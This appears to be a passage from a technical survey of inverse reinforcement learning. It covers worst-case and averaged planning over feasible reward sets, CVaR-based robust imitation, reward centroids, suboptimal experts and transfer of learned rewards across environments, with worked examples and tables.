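- **Behaviour in training.** The robot tends to match the feature totals it would have produced there. Apprenticeship learning similarly compares a policy with the expert.
- **All possible trajectories.** The reference is the logarithm of the sum of exp(return) over all trajectories. This is a smoothed version of the best achievable return, so the comparison resembles regret.

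Training behaviour was the best reference in their tests. They think this is because the training and test maps were similar, and they expect the best reference to depend on the situation.

A different reference can reverse what the cautious policy does. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) study a grid of white and red cells. One demonstration stays on white cells and leaves through an exit, which suggests that red cells are worse but doesn't show how much worse. They assign probabilities to the possible rewards and look for the policy with the highest average return over the worst 5% of them. This average is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a less extreme criterion than the single worst case.

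Brown and colleagues' policy took a shortcut through a red cell when it started from a part of the grid that the demonstration did not cover. Some of the worst-case reward functions penalize white cells almost as much as red ones, so a long path over white is risky too. When they subtracted the demonstrator's return from the policy's, the most cautious policy avoided red completely. Penalties on white cells also lower the demonstrator's return, so they matter less in this comparison.

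The same experiment shows how doubt about the expert's reliability affects the policy. Brown and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator occasionally made mistakes, and the shortcut-taking policy departed from the demonstrated action in one state. When they assumed that mistakes were much rarer, the policy matched every demonstrated action.

### When caution is worth its cost

In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli object that worst-case methods can be "overly conservative", and they average over the feasible set instead. Their criticism covers minimax regret, which they had proposed earlier and defended in the robustness paper on the grounds that the learner knows which rewards are feasible but not how likely each one is. The reward centroids paper doesn't measure how much return the worst-case policy gives up.

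Brown and colleagues made the objection in more detail in 2020. They describe a robot that avoids a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava, and a car that never merges onto a busy highway. They propose to maximise

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

where the user chooses λ between 0 and 1. This makes it possible to measure the cost of caution, although the formula requires probabilities for the rewards and CVaR is milder than a true worst case.

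In one test by Brown and colleagues, a factory can replace ageing machine parts at a known average cost or leave them and risk rare but very expensive damage. The policy with the best average return never replaces parts, while the most cautious policy always replaces them in the oldest machines and sometimes does so earlier. Accepting a slightly lower average return greatly improved the result in the worst 1% of cases.

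Caution lowers average reward more in a cart-pole test from *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021). The reward at each step is b times the cart's position, where b is one of seven evenly spaced values from −1 to 0.2. If these are equally likely, a cart one unit to the left of the centre earns 0.4 per step on average and −0.2 at worst. The maximin choice is to stay at the centre, where the reward is always 0, which gives up an average of 0.4 per step to avoid a possible loss of 0.2. In the experiment, policies with more weight on CVaR did better in the bad cases and worse on average.

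Minimax regret would be less conservative here. If the cart could hold any position from −1 to 1, minimax regret would place it at −2/3. The cart would earn about 0.27 per step on average and −0.13 at worst, which keeps two thirds of the average gain. The objection is therefore much stronger against maximin return than against minimax regret in this example.

In a driving experiment in *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), the more robust policies drove more slowly in an unfamiliar environment with obstacles on the road, and they hit obstacles less often and at lower speeds. The non-robust policies almost always drove at full speed, because driving fast had earned more reward on familiar roads. The agent had learned several reward models, and some of them scored a collision on the road like the collisions in a ditch that it had already seen. These models influenced the robust policies, while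 the average over all the models still favoured speed.

The main defence of caution is that some mistakes are irreversible. At γ = 0.95, an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step can expect a discounted total of 20. If an unknown cell might destroy the agent, a detour that reduces this total by 1 is worthwhile whenever the chance of destruction is above 5%. If the cell would only give a single penalty of 2, the detour is worthwhile only when the chance of the penalty is above 50%. The agent can also learn from the smaller mistake and avoid that terrain next time.

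This calculation uses probabilities, so an agent that trusts them can avoid lava by maximising its average return. The case for a worst-case criterion is stronger when nobody knows whether the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 10%, or when even a small chance is unacceptable. It also requires a safe alternative with tolerable drawbacks. Brown and colleagues contrast a self-driving car that sees a strange object in its lane with a vacuuming robot that meets a new floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, because a collision could be catastrophic and avoiding it is only a minor inconvenience. A mistake by the robot would do much less harm, so refusing to clean any unfamiliar floor would be excessive. For the car that never merges, waiting means never finishing the journey, so the possibility of harm alone doesn't justify it.

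Asking for help can reduce the reward an agent loses by being cautious, because the agent can find out whether something is lava or gold before deciding to avoid it. *Learning to Be Cautious* includes tasks with this option, and its agents almost never tried to ask for help when none was available.

Even where caution is justified, the planner has to represent the irreversible harm correctly. In Huang and colleagues' grid, the penalty for a red cell could be at most 1 per step, so the maximin planner would cross one if the only detour carried a larger total penalty. If a red cell could destroy the robot, the reward limits or the dynamics would have to include that possibility. Otherwise, the planner could send the robot across a red cell and still calculate a small worst-case loss.

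## Averaging over the set instead of guarding against its worst member

Instead of preparing for the worst feasible reward, a planner can give each feasible reward a weight and minimise its average regret. This is much easier to compute than minimax regret. Let the weights add up to one, and let r̄ be the weighted average of the rewards. For any policy π,

average regret of π = average of [max over π′ of J(π′,r)] − average of J(π,r)
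= constant − J(π,r̄).

The best achievable return under each reward does not depend on π, so its average is a constant. The average of J(π,r) equals J(π,r̄), where r̄ is the average reward, because the return is linear in the reward. Minimising average regret is therefore ordinary planning with the single reward r̄. In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli adapt this argument from Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. The argument also holds when the new task adds constraints, such as a fuel limit.

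The weights are hard to choose. In the two-route case, equal weights on w₁ and w₂ give the top route an average regret of 10 and the bottom route 5, so the planner takes the bottom route. If w₁ has more than two thirds of the weight, the planner takes the top route. The demonstration fits both rewards, so it can't determine the weights.

### Why equal weights are not neutral

Averaging all feasible rewards with equal weights is impossible because the set is unbounded and the average would diverge. The usual substitute is a *uniform average*, which gives equal weight to every feasible reward whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this still builds in an assumption, because it makes some expert policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any demonstrations.

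Their example has two states, each with two actions. In s₁, one action stays and the other moves to s₂. In s₂, both actions stay. As γ approaches 1, only the rewards that the agent can collect forever matter. Consider an expert that stays in s₁ and would take the first action in s₂. This policy is optimal in both states if

r(s₁,stay) ≥ r(s₂,first) ≥ r(s₂,second).

The four reward entries fill a hypercube of volume 2⁴ = 16. The reward for moving to s₂ can take any value, which contributes a factor of 2. The other three entries fill a cube of volume 8, and one of their six possible orders satisfies the condition. The feasible rewards therefore have volume 2 × 8/6 = 8/3. There are four deterministic policies, so a neutral weighting would give each a volume of 4.

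The two policies that leave s₁ have volume 16/3 each. Leaving is more likely because s₂ gives a choice of two rewards, while staying in s₁ gives only one. The larger of two random numbers exceeds a third two times out of three.

Noisy experts have a similar problem. With one state, two actions and λ = 1, the set of feasible rewards has a volume of 2 if the expert chooses both actions equally often, and 2 − ln 2, or about 1.3, if it splits its choices one third to two thirds. If the expert takes one action more than about 88% of the time, no reward between −1 and 1 explains its behaviour, because the rewards for the two actions would have to differ by more than 2.

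### Limits on values and deviation costs

Lazzati and Metelli propose limiting the values V(s) and deviation costs c(s,a) instead of the rewards. For an optimal expert, they give equal weight to every reward with

|V(s)| ≤ C₁k and c(s,a) ≤ C₂.

The constants C₁ and C₂ are the same for all policies, but k depends on which policy is optimal because the formula that turns V and c into a reward stretches volumes by different amounts for different policies. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the stretch is ten times as large for a policy that leaves s₁ as for one that stays. The factor k cancels this difference, so every deterministic policy gets the same volume. For noisy experts, the stretch is the same for all policies, so fixed limits are enough.

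The average reward over the bounded part of the feasible set is the *reward centroid*. For an optimal expert that takes one action per state, we can find it almost without calculation. V(s) is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages zero and the shaping term disappears. The average reward is then 0 for the expert's action and −C₂/2 for any other action in a state the expert visits. Adding C₂/2 to every reward and dividing by C₂/2 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so C₁ and C₂ drop out. The centroids for the three models of behaviour, after rescaling, are:

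- **Optimal expert:** 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others in visited states, and 1/A for every action in unvisited states, where each of the A actions is equally likely to be the best.
- **Entropy-regularised expert:** log π_E(a|s).
- **Softmax expert:** log( π_E(a|s) / max π_E(·|s) ).

The formulas for noisy experts assume that the expert reaches every state. If the model of behaviour is correct, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

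The new environment is a harder test. Suppose a softmax driver took the ring road on 73% of evenings before the roadworks. The centroid gives the ring road 0 and the high street about −1. It ignores delays, so the planner keeps taking the ring road however often it is blocked. This suits the driver who doesn't mind delay, but the driver who counts minutes loses four minutes an evening.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that this happens generally. If an optimal or softmax expert visits every state and the new task has no extra constraints, planning with the centroid repeats the expert's preferred actions under any new dynamics. Averaging then produces the same policy as behavioural cloning, so the learner loses the main advantage of inferring a reward. Planning with the centroid can still produce something new if the expert left some states unvisited or if constraints rule out the expert's actions.

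The entropy-regularised centroid can depart from cloning less sensibly, because it makes the planner prefer states where the expert was predictable. Its reward is negative even for the expert's favourite action, unless the expert always takes it. The reward is −0.69 per step in a state where the expert splits its choices evenly between two actions, but can be as high as −0.01 in one where it takes the same action 99% of the time. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers had considered this reward for imitation and found that it could cause errors in new environments. They justify it as the choice that minimises average error when the learner has no further assumptions.

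### How much data the centroid needs

The centroids depend only on the expert's policy and the states it visits, so the learner can estimate them from recorded demonstrations without knowing the old dynamics. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the learner recovers the centroid exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

log(n/δ) / p_min

trajectories. Here n is the number of states the expert visits, and p_min is the smallest probability that a trajectory includes any one of them. Each trajectory must have at least as many steps as the environment has states. With 100 visited states, the rarest of which appears in 1% of trajectories, about 760 trajectories are enough for 95% confidence.

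Noisy experts require far more data because the learner has to estimate probabilities and take their logarithms. For an entropy-regularised expert, the published bound for an error of at most ε in every entry is

16 log²(4SA/δ) / (p_min ε² π_min)

trajectories, where π_min is a known lower limit on the expert's action probabilities. With 5 actions, π_min = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 4 × 10⁸. The lemmas in the proof actually give π_min² in the denominator, which raises the figure to about 7 × 10⁹. The published rate is probably still correct, because a sharper inequality for relative errors (a multiplicative Chernoff bound) would give it. The bound for a softmax expert is a little over twice as large.

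An error of ε in the centroid changes the best achievable return under the centroid reward by at most ε/(1 − γ). These guarantees concern only the difference between the estimated and the exact centroid, so they don't limit how much the policy loses under the expert's true reward.

### A grid with reversed arrows

Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroids in simulations on a 10×10 grid, assuming exact knowledge of the expert's policy in the states the expert visits. The agent can move in four directions or stay put. In the new environment, each directional move takes the agent the opposite way, while staying put works as before. Some versions also forbid the agent from entering certain cells.

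The optimal expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. Lazzati and Metelli compared the centroid policy with a "mimic", the policy whose occupancy measure in the new environment is closest to the expert's in the old one. The two policies were similar, and both tended to replay the expert's actions. The mimic gives more weight to states that the expert visited often or early, whereas the centroid treats all visited states equally. Results for the noisy experts were much the same.

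Suppose the expert started away from the edge of the grid, took three steps right, and stopped. In the new environment, the left and right arrows are swapped. A planner with γ′ = 0.95 gives up the reward for replaying the expert's first three actions, uses the left arrow to reach the stopping cell, and stays there, earning 1 per step. With γ′ = 0.7, the stopping cell is too far away to be worth reaching, so the planner presses the right arrow in the starting cell, then returns and presses it again. If the expert wanted to reach the stopping cell, only the planner with γ′ = 0.95 does what the expert wanted.

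The simulations had no true reward, so they show how the centroid policies behave but not how well they serve the expert.

### The swapped exits under both averages

In the two-exit example, the two ways of averaging give opposite advice after the exits swap. Start with the uniform average over rewards between −1 and 1. The expert's choice of action 1 implies (x₁ − x₂) + 9(l − r) ≥ 0. Because the exits count nine times as much as the first step, this is almost the same as l ≥ r. The larger of two random numbers between −1 and 1 averages 1/3 and the smaller averages −1/3, so l − r averages about 2/3. The choice reveals little about x₁ − x₂, which averages about zero. After the swap, the value of action 1 minus that of action 2 is therefore about

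0 − 9 × 2/3 = −6

on average. Exact integration gives −5.9. The planner always takes action 2, which is better under 93% of these rewards.

For the average over bounded values and costs, we can use the expression derived earlier for the swapped exits. The value of action 1 minus that of action 2 is

1.8(V(R) − V(L)) + c,

where c is the cost of action 2 in the original environment. V(R) and V(L) both average zero and c averages C₂/2, so the mean difference is positive and the planner always takes action 1.

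The two averages imply different reasons for the expert's choice of action 1. Under the uniform average, the expert almost certainly preferred exit L, and that preference reverses the choice when the exits swap. Under the other average, l and r are equal, so only the action itself explains the choice.

The second average favours action 1 only weakly. Lazzati and Metelli guarantee that their set contains all rewards between −1 and 1 if C₁ and C₂ are both at least 19 (at γ = 0.9). When both equal 19, V ranges from about −88 to 88, and c from 0 to 19. The mean difference is 9.5, but the difference under a single reward ranges from about −317 to 337, and action 1 is better under only 53% of the rewards.

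A seemingly irrelevant detail can also reverse the planner's choice. Suppose each exit has two actions, both of which stay there. The centroid gives 1 per step for the expert's action in L and 1/2 per step in R, which the expert never visited. After the swap, action 1 is worth 1 + 9 × 1/2 = 5.5 and action 2 is worth 0 + 9 × 1 = 9, so the planner now takes action 2.

The uniform average is just as sensitive to the limits on l and r. With the limits of ±1/9 considered earlier, the mean difference is exactly zero, but with narrower limits the planner takes action 1.

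Neutrality between policies does not settle which average is better. In the original two-exit environment, the uniform average also gives both policies the same volume, by symmetry, yet it leads to the opposite advice. The expert's policy is already known when the planner averages, so the advice depends on how the weight is spread within that policy's feasible set. Giving each policy the same total weight doesn't determine that spread. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that their weighting can be biased in a new environment. They treat it as a mathematical tool and don't assume that the expert's reward was drawn from it.

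If a planner does have reason to trust a weighting, it can calculate what caution costs on average. For the uniform average, the figures after the swap are:

| Probability of action 1 | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 4 |
| 1/6 | 1.05 | 10/3 |
| 1 | 5.96 | 20 |

On average, the minimax-regret policy in the middle row loses about 1 more per run than always taking action 2, but it lowers the largest regret from 4 to 3.3.

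### Averaging over the worst tail

A guaranteed loss of 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100 are equally bad on average. Brown and colleagues' Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL) lets the user give more weight to bad outcomes without planning only for the worst one. It starts from a probability distribution over rewards, so each policy has a distribution of returns. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the bad end of that distribution by averaging the return over the worst 1 − α of cases. A simpler measure is the *value at risk* at level α, the highest return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α.

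In the toll example, suppose a dollar is worth between zero and one minute, with all values equally likely. The toll road's return is then uniformly distributed between −25 and −20. At α = 0.95, its value at risk is −24.75 and its CVaR is about −24.9. If the road also had a 1% chance of a return of −1,000, the value at risk would hardly change, but the CVaR would fall to about −220. Optimising value at risk is also NP-hard, while CVaR can be optimised with a linear program.

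BROIL gives the average return a weight of λ and CVaR a weight of 1 − λ. Without the rare disaster, the toll road averages −22.5 and the free road always returns −23. BROIL takes the toll road when only the average counts (λ = 1) and the free road when only the tail counts (λ = 0). It switches from the free road to the toll road as λ rises past about 0.79.

To compute a policy, Brown and colleagues draw a sample of rewards and use the identity

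CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − (average of max(0, σ − return)) / (1 − α) ].

For any threshold σ, the fraction penalises returns below σ, and the best σ is the value at risk. Each sampled return is linear in the policy's occupancy measure, so one linear program can find both the policy and σ. Solving it for a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop once the sampled rewards were available. The program requires known dynamics and a finite number of states, so *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* derives a gradient-based version for continuous problems with unknown dynamics.

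The user can replace the return with the policy's advantage over the demonstrator. The same program could handle regret against the best policy, because the planner can compute the best return for each sampled reward once and treat it as a constant. Sampling avoids the hard search for the worst reward, but it protects only against rewards near those in the sample. The average over the tail is also less extreme than the maximum. After the exits swap, always taking action 2 has a maximum regret of 4, but its average regret over the worst 5% of rewards in the uniform average is about 1.3.

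Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on two small problems, with 2,000 sampled rewards in each. The factory problem described earlier used a known distribution of costs and no demonstrations. The cost of leaving a part in place had a low average but a long tail that grew as the machine aged.

The experiment on the grid of red and white cells compared BROIL with two earlier methods. A linear-programming version of apprenticeship learning, which assumes an adversarial reward, avoided red cells. But matching the demonstrator's feature totals made its policy highly random, so it often took a long time to reach the exit. Maximum entropy IRL, which doesn't account for risk, sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. The version of BROIL that measures performance against the demonstrator did better than both methods, on average and in the worst 5% of cases.

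That comparison favoured BROIL because Brown and colleagues scored every method on the same reward distribution that BROIL had optimised for. The experiment shows that the optimisation works and that the earlier methods can be improved on, but it can't show that the distribution describes real demonstrators.

### What a prior adds and what it assumes

The distribution comes from a *prior*, which gives the probability of each reward before accounting for the demonstrations. Bayes' rule multiplies this probability by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward. A prior lets the planner treat some feasible rewards as unlikely, which neither worst-case criterion can do. It is most useful when it is based on real information, such as a factory's repair records or rewards learned from similar tasks.

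Without such information, the prior depends on conventions, much as a bounding set does. In the grid experiment, Brown and colleagues scaled every vector of feature weights to length 1. This doesn't change which policy is best under any single reward, but it does change how much each reward contributes to the average and to the tail. They also assumed a softmax demonstrator with β = 0.1 in the notation used here, so an action 0.1 worse than the best one is about 37% as likely to be chosen. The tail depends most heavily on these choices. With 2,000 samples, the worst 1% contains only 20 rewards. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety, since it protects only against uncertainty in the learned distribution.

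Part of the prior's influence never fades here, whereas in many statistical problems a poor prior matters less as data accumulate. All the feasible rewards for a noisy expert predict the same behaviour in the original environment, so more demonstrations there leave their relative probabilities unchanged. The same holds for an optimal expert if the model assigns the same probability to its behaviour under every feasible reward. In the two-exit example, the prior alone would still determine what to do after the swap.

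## Shrinking the set with more experts and more environments

When several experts share the same reward, the feasible set is the intersection of the sets the learner would get from each expert separately. Adding an expert can only remove rewards from it, so if the learner's assumptions about the experts are correct, extra demonstrations never weaken a worst-case guarantee.

They may not strengthen it either. Suppose an optimal expert takes action 1 in the original two-exit environment, and another expert there takes action 2. The learner knows that the second expert loses at most ξ compared with the best policy. In that environment, action 1 is then better than action 2 by between 0 and ξ. With rewards between −1 and 1, minimax regret after the exits swap is as follows:

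| Second expert's largest possible loss ξ | Action 1 minus action 2, swapped exits | Probability of action 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −20 to 4 | 1/6 | 3.3 |
| 16 | −20 to 4 | 1/6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | −8 to 4 | 1/3 | 2.7 |
| 1 | −5 to 4 | 4/9 | 2.2 |
| 0 | −4 to 4 | 1/2 | 2 |

A limit of 20 excludes no feasible rewards, because none makes action 2 worse than that. The limit improves the planner's guarantee only if it is below 16. A limit of 16 removes some rewards but keeps the one under which action 1 is worst after the swap, so the guarantee stays the same.

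### Imperfect experts alongside an optimal one

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study learning from experts of differing skill. Their example is a racing team that can watch professionals, test drivers and beginners, and has some idea of how far each falls short. They assume the learner knows, for each imperfect expert, a limit ξ on how much return that expert loses from any state compared with optimal behaviour.

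In the formula for feasible rewards, each imperfect expert adds linear constraints on the deviation costs c. Wherever the expert starts, the costs it incurs must satisfy

expected value of Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ≤ ξ.

For example, if the expert takes an action 10% of the time in some state, that action can lose at most 10ξ in value there. An expert that takes only the optimal expert's actions loses no value, so it adds no information. The most useful imperfect experts behave very differently from the optimal one but lose little value.

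These constraints do not involve the values V. The learner therefore can't tell how much of the experts' preference came from the exits, no matter how many imperfect experts it watches in one environment. This is why the largest regret in the last row of the table is 2 rather than zero. Poiani and colleagues prove that the extra experts also make the set harder to estimate, requiring more samples than the single-expert version, and that uniform sampling is the best possible in the worst case if the imperfect experts are close enough to optimal.

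### Learning without an optimal expert

Kim and colleagues do without the optimal expert. Each expert k has an occupancy measure d_k and a *declared gap* ε_k, an upper limit on its loss. A reward is feasible if every expert's loss under it is at most that expert's declared gap. Returns here include the factor 1 − γ, so an expert's return is Σ d_k(s,a) r(s,a). The conditions are linear, since a reward is feasible exactly when some values V satisfy

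V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every state and action, and
(1 − γ) × (average of V over starting states) − Σ d_k(s,a) r(s,a) ≤ ε_k for every expert.

A new expert removes at least one reward exactly when its declared gap is smaller than its largest regret over the current set. Checking this requires a search for the worst reward, the same search that makes minimax regret hard to compute. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary. The set shrinks if the new gap is below α/Z, where Z is the number of state-action pairs that earlier experts visited and α is the share of the new expert's occupancy outside those pairs.

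The proof uses a reward of 1/Z on each of the Z visited pairs and 0 elsewhere. All the earlier experts are optimal under this reward, but the new expert loses α/Z. With 200 visited pairs and α = 0.3, the declared gap must be below 0.0015. The threshold is this small because the rewards sum to one, and it would be 0.3 if each visited pair earned 1.

Shrinking the set is useful only if the remaining rewards lead to good behaviour. Kim and colleagues measure this by the largest loss of the true optimal policy under any reward still in the set. We call this loss the *mismatch*. If it is zero, every remaining reward makes that policy optimal. They prove two upper bounds on the mismatch, both assuming that the declared gaps exclude none of the rewards the learner wants to recover.

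If some mixture of the experts behaves almost optimally, the mismatch is at most the mixture's average declared gap plus the sum of the absolute differences between its occupancy measure and the optimal policy's. For example, if the average gap is 0.02 and the differences sum to 0.05, the mismatch is at most 0.07.

The other bound doesn't need a near-optimal expert. It relies on an identity that holds for any reward:

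expert's loss = optimal policy's loss + optimal policy's lead over the expert.

If the sum exceeds the expert's declared gap, the reward is infeasible. The mismatch is therefore at most δ if, for every reward under which the optimal policy loses more than δ, some expert trails that policy by enough to exceed its gap. Kim and colleagues state this condition relative to a reference reward, under which that policy is optimal and the expert's loss is within δ of its declared gap. Under each reward that must be ruled out, the policy's lead over the expert must be larger than under the reference reward.

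This condition is more demanding than it looks. Suppose two shortcuts on the way home each save five minutes. Driver A knows only one of them and driver B only the other, so each loses five minutes, and the learner knows this. A reward under which each shortcut is five minutes worse than the ordinary road is also feasible, because each driver takes one shortcut and would again lose five minutes. The policy that is optimal under the true reward takes both shortcuts, so it would lose ten minutes under this one. The mismatch is therefore twice either driver's gap, even though the drivers cover both shortcuts between them.

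Kim and colleagues solve this problem with a rule for choosing a reward from the remaining set. The rule picks the feasible reward with the largest difference between the experts' average return and the return of a baseline policy known to be much worse, such as acting at random. If the baseline driver takes neither shortcut, the rule values each shortcut at five minutes saved, the most the declared gaps allow. The best policy under that reward takes both shortcuts, though neither expert took both.

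A worst-case planner keeps the whole feasible set instead of selecting one reward from it, so it needs further evidence to shrink the set. Kim and colleagues show that comparisons between experts can provide this evidence, because knowing that one expert outperforms another by at least a given amount adds another linear constraint. If the learner knows that each driver beats the baseline by at least five minutes, the only remaining possibility is that each shortcut saves exactly five minutes.

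### Experiments with partial experts

Kim and colleagues tested the selection rule on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent to another cell. Each expert provided 100 trajectories of 40 steps and had a declared gap of 0.1. An expert that didn't know about a portal acted as if it were not there. The comparison method was maximum entropy IRL. The table gives the true optimal policy's loss under the selected reward, averaged over 20 maps:

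| What the experts know | Method | Loss with 1 expert | Loss with 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert k knows k portals | Selection rule | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Expert k knows k portals | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each expert knows one different portal | Selection rule | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each expert knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy IRL assigns high rewards to whatever the experts do often, so it treats a mistake that most of them share as a preference. The feasible-set method requires only that no expert's mistakes reduce its return by more than its declared gap.

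A constant reward would get a perfect score of zero on this measure while giving no guidance. The selection rule is designed to avoid such rewards, but the figures don't measure how well a policy trained on the selected reward would do under the true one. They also describe only one selected reward, so they are better evidence that the rule works than that the mismatch is small across the whole set.

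In a second experiment, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to score solutions to arithmetic problems. A correct solution called up to five tools, such as addition and division, in the right order. Each of the five experts could use only one tool. Kim and colleagues counted how often the trained model scored the correct solution above one with at most one wrong tool call. This rate rose from 0.637 with one expert to 0.752 with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 that a constant score would achieve.

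### When the declared gap is too small

Declaring too large a gap leaves unnecessary rewards in the set and makes the planner too cautious, while declaring too small a gap can exclude the true reward. In the two-exit example, suppose both experts want to be in L (l = 1 and the rest zero), and the learner believes that the expert who took action 2 lost at most 1 when it actually lost 9. After the exits swap, the planner takes action 1 with probability 4/9 and loses 4 on average, although it calculated a maximum regret of 2.2. Without the second expert, it would have lost 1.5.

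The learner can't tell from the set that it has overrated the experts, however badly, because constant rewards satisfy every declared gap and the intersection therefore never becomes empty. Comparisons between experts could reveal the error, because no constant reward is consistent with one expert outperforming another.

When the gaps are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with large values and lowering them while monitoring performance on validation data. This requires some measure of performance besides the demonstrations. They describe finding better ways to set the gaps as an important open problem.

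### Watching the expert in a second environment

Only a change of dynamics can reveal V, so adding a second environment can shrink the feasible set more than adding many experts in the first. The second cart-pole expert, for example, had learned on a track with a different block.

Suppose the optimal expert who took action 1 in the original two-exit environment now acts in one where both actions lead to L. The exits no longer affect its choice, so the choice shows whether it prefers action 1 or action 2 for its own sake:

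- If it takes action 2, it must have taken action 1 originally to reach L. After the exits swap, action 2 is best under every feasible reward, and the largest regret falls to zero.
- If it takes action 1, the value of action 1 minus that of action 2 after the swap still ranges from −18 to 4. The largest regret falls only slightly, from 3.33 to 3.27.

How much an extra environment helps can therefore depend on what the expert does there.

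A noisy expert is more informative because its action frequencies show how strong its preferences are. Let u = x₁ − x₂ and w = 9(l − r). The learner can infer u + w from the original environment and u from the second one, so it can calculate u − w, the difference after the swap. If u + w is 1 and u is −0.5, then w is 1.5 and u − w is −2, so action 2 is better by exactly 2.

Even these two environments leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding 1 to both x₁ and x₂ changes no choice in either one, but it could change the choice in a new environment where the agent can stay in the start state. If the expert can act in the new environment, the learner can copy the expert. A second environment is useful when the expert cannot act there or when the learner will face many new environments.

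### How different the dynamics must be

For a noisy expert whose policy the learner knows everywhere, the feasible rewards are the true reward plus any shaping term for the expert's environment. With experts in two environments, only the shaping terms common to both remain. These always include constants, and if they include nothing else, the reward is known up to a constant and transfers to any dynamics. Researchers had previously expressed this condition as a rank test on a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics.

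The rank test has a yes-or-no answer, so two environments can pass it even if they are almost identical. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that passing is not enough when the learner has only finite data. In its example, the expert earns 1 per step in state 1 and nothing in state 0. The next state hardly depends on the action in either environment, so the expert acts almost at random. The opposite reward, −1 in state 1, explains this behaviour nearly as well as the true one. The two environments pass the test, but planning with the opposite reward loses about 4.8 in a new environment where the agent can stay in state 1.

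In the two-exit example, suppose each estimate of the noisy expert's preference may be off by up to 0.05. If both actions lead to L in the second environment, u − w is off by at most 0.15. If the second environment instead only sends the agent to the wrong exit on 1% of runs, the learner gets an estimate of u + 0.98w. It then has to work out w from a difference of 0.02w, so u − w can be off by about 10.

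Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the environments are with an angle. The shaping terms for each environment form a flat space with as many dimensions as there are states. Any two such spaces share the direction of constant rewards, so the smallest angle between them, the first principal angle, is zero. The *second principal angle* θ is the smallest angle that remains after setting aside one shared direction. If both experts lose at most ε̂ under the learned reward, then in any environment the policy trained on that reward loses at most

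ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

under the true one. The constants η and σ depend on the problem and on how noisy the experts are. Reducing θ from 60° to 6° makes the bound about 90 times larger.

The result covers regularised experts, including entropy-regularised ones, and assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency. The constants in the bound can be enormous. For an entropy-regularised expert with γ = 0.9, five actions, rewards up to 1 and an entropy bonus of weight 1, two factors alone multiply to about 10¹⁷. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and note that the bound is for the worst case. They also expect similar guarantees for optimal experts to be difficult to obtain without further restrictions on the reward.

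Their experiment supports the role of the angle θ. Two experts crossed a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind, and each provided between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. Stronger winds made the environments more different and increased θ. The learned reward then transferred better, both to a grid with a south wind and to one with no wind where each action had the effect that another had before.

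### Choosing the tasks

The learner can do even better if it chooses where the expert acts. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person whose hidden reward, which covers things like safety and courtesy, stays the same across tasks. Each task adds a known reward, such as points for parking the car. The hidden reward depends only on the state, so the learner only needs to know it up to a constant.

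If the learner can choose the tasks freely, it can find the hidden reward of every state by binary search. In each state, one action stays put and the other leads to a reference state with reward zero. A person acting optimally stays when the sum of the hidden reward and the task's reward is positive, and leaves when it is negative. Each task therefore halves the possible range of the hidden reward in all states at once. If the hidden rewards are known to lie between −1 and 1, ten tasks determine each state's reward to within 0.001, regardless of the number of states.

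Usually the learner has to take tasks as they come. Amin and colleagues let it propose a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy loses more than ε. The learner uses the ellipsoid method, planning with the reward at the ellipsoid's centre. Each demonstration rules out half of the ellipsoid. If the reward has d unknown parameters between −1 and 1, the number of such mistakes is at most

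2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

however many tasks arrive and whoever chooses them. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,100 mistakes. No method can guarantee fewer than about d log(1/ε) in the worst case, ignoring constants. If the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of revealing the whole policy's behaviour, the upper bound grows roughly by a factor of 1/ε².

Unlike a worst-case guarantee, this one limits how many serious mistakes the learner makes over its lifetime, but not how bad any of them is. The learner plans with a central estimate, so it may walk into lava once before it learns that lava is bad. It may also never identify the reward. If the same task repeats, the learner copies the first demonstration and learns nothing more, which does no harm until the task changes.

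### Designing environments for the expert

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the learner choose environments by expected regret. The learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards and looks for the dynamics that attain

max over dynamics of min over policies of average regret.

They call this criterion maximin regret, but it averages over rewards and takes the worst case only over dynamics. Planning with the mean reward minimises average regret, so the criterion selects the environment where the learner's current best policy has the highest expected regret. If that regret is zero, planning with the mean reward is optimal in every available environment.

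The learner could move the obstacles in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, and it saw two expert trajectories per maze. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the others. Random mazes did not reveal all the goals either, and some had no route to any goal.

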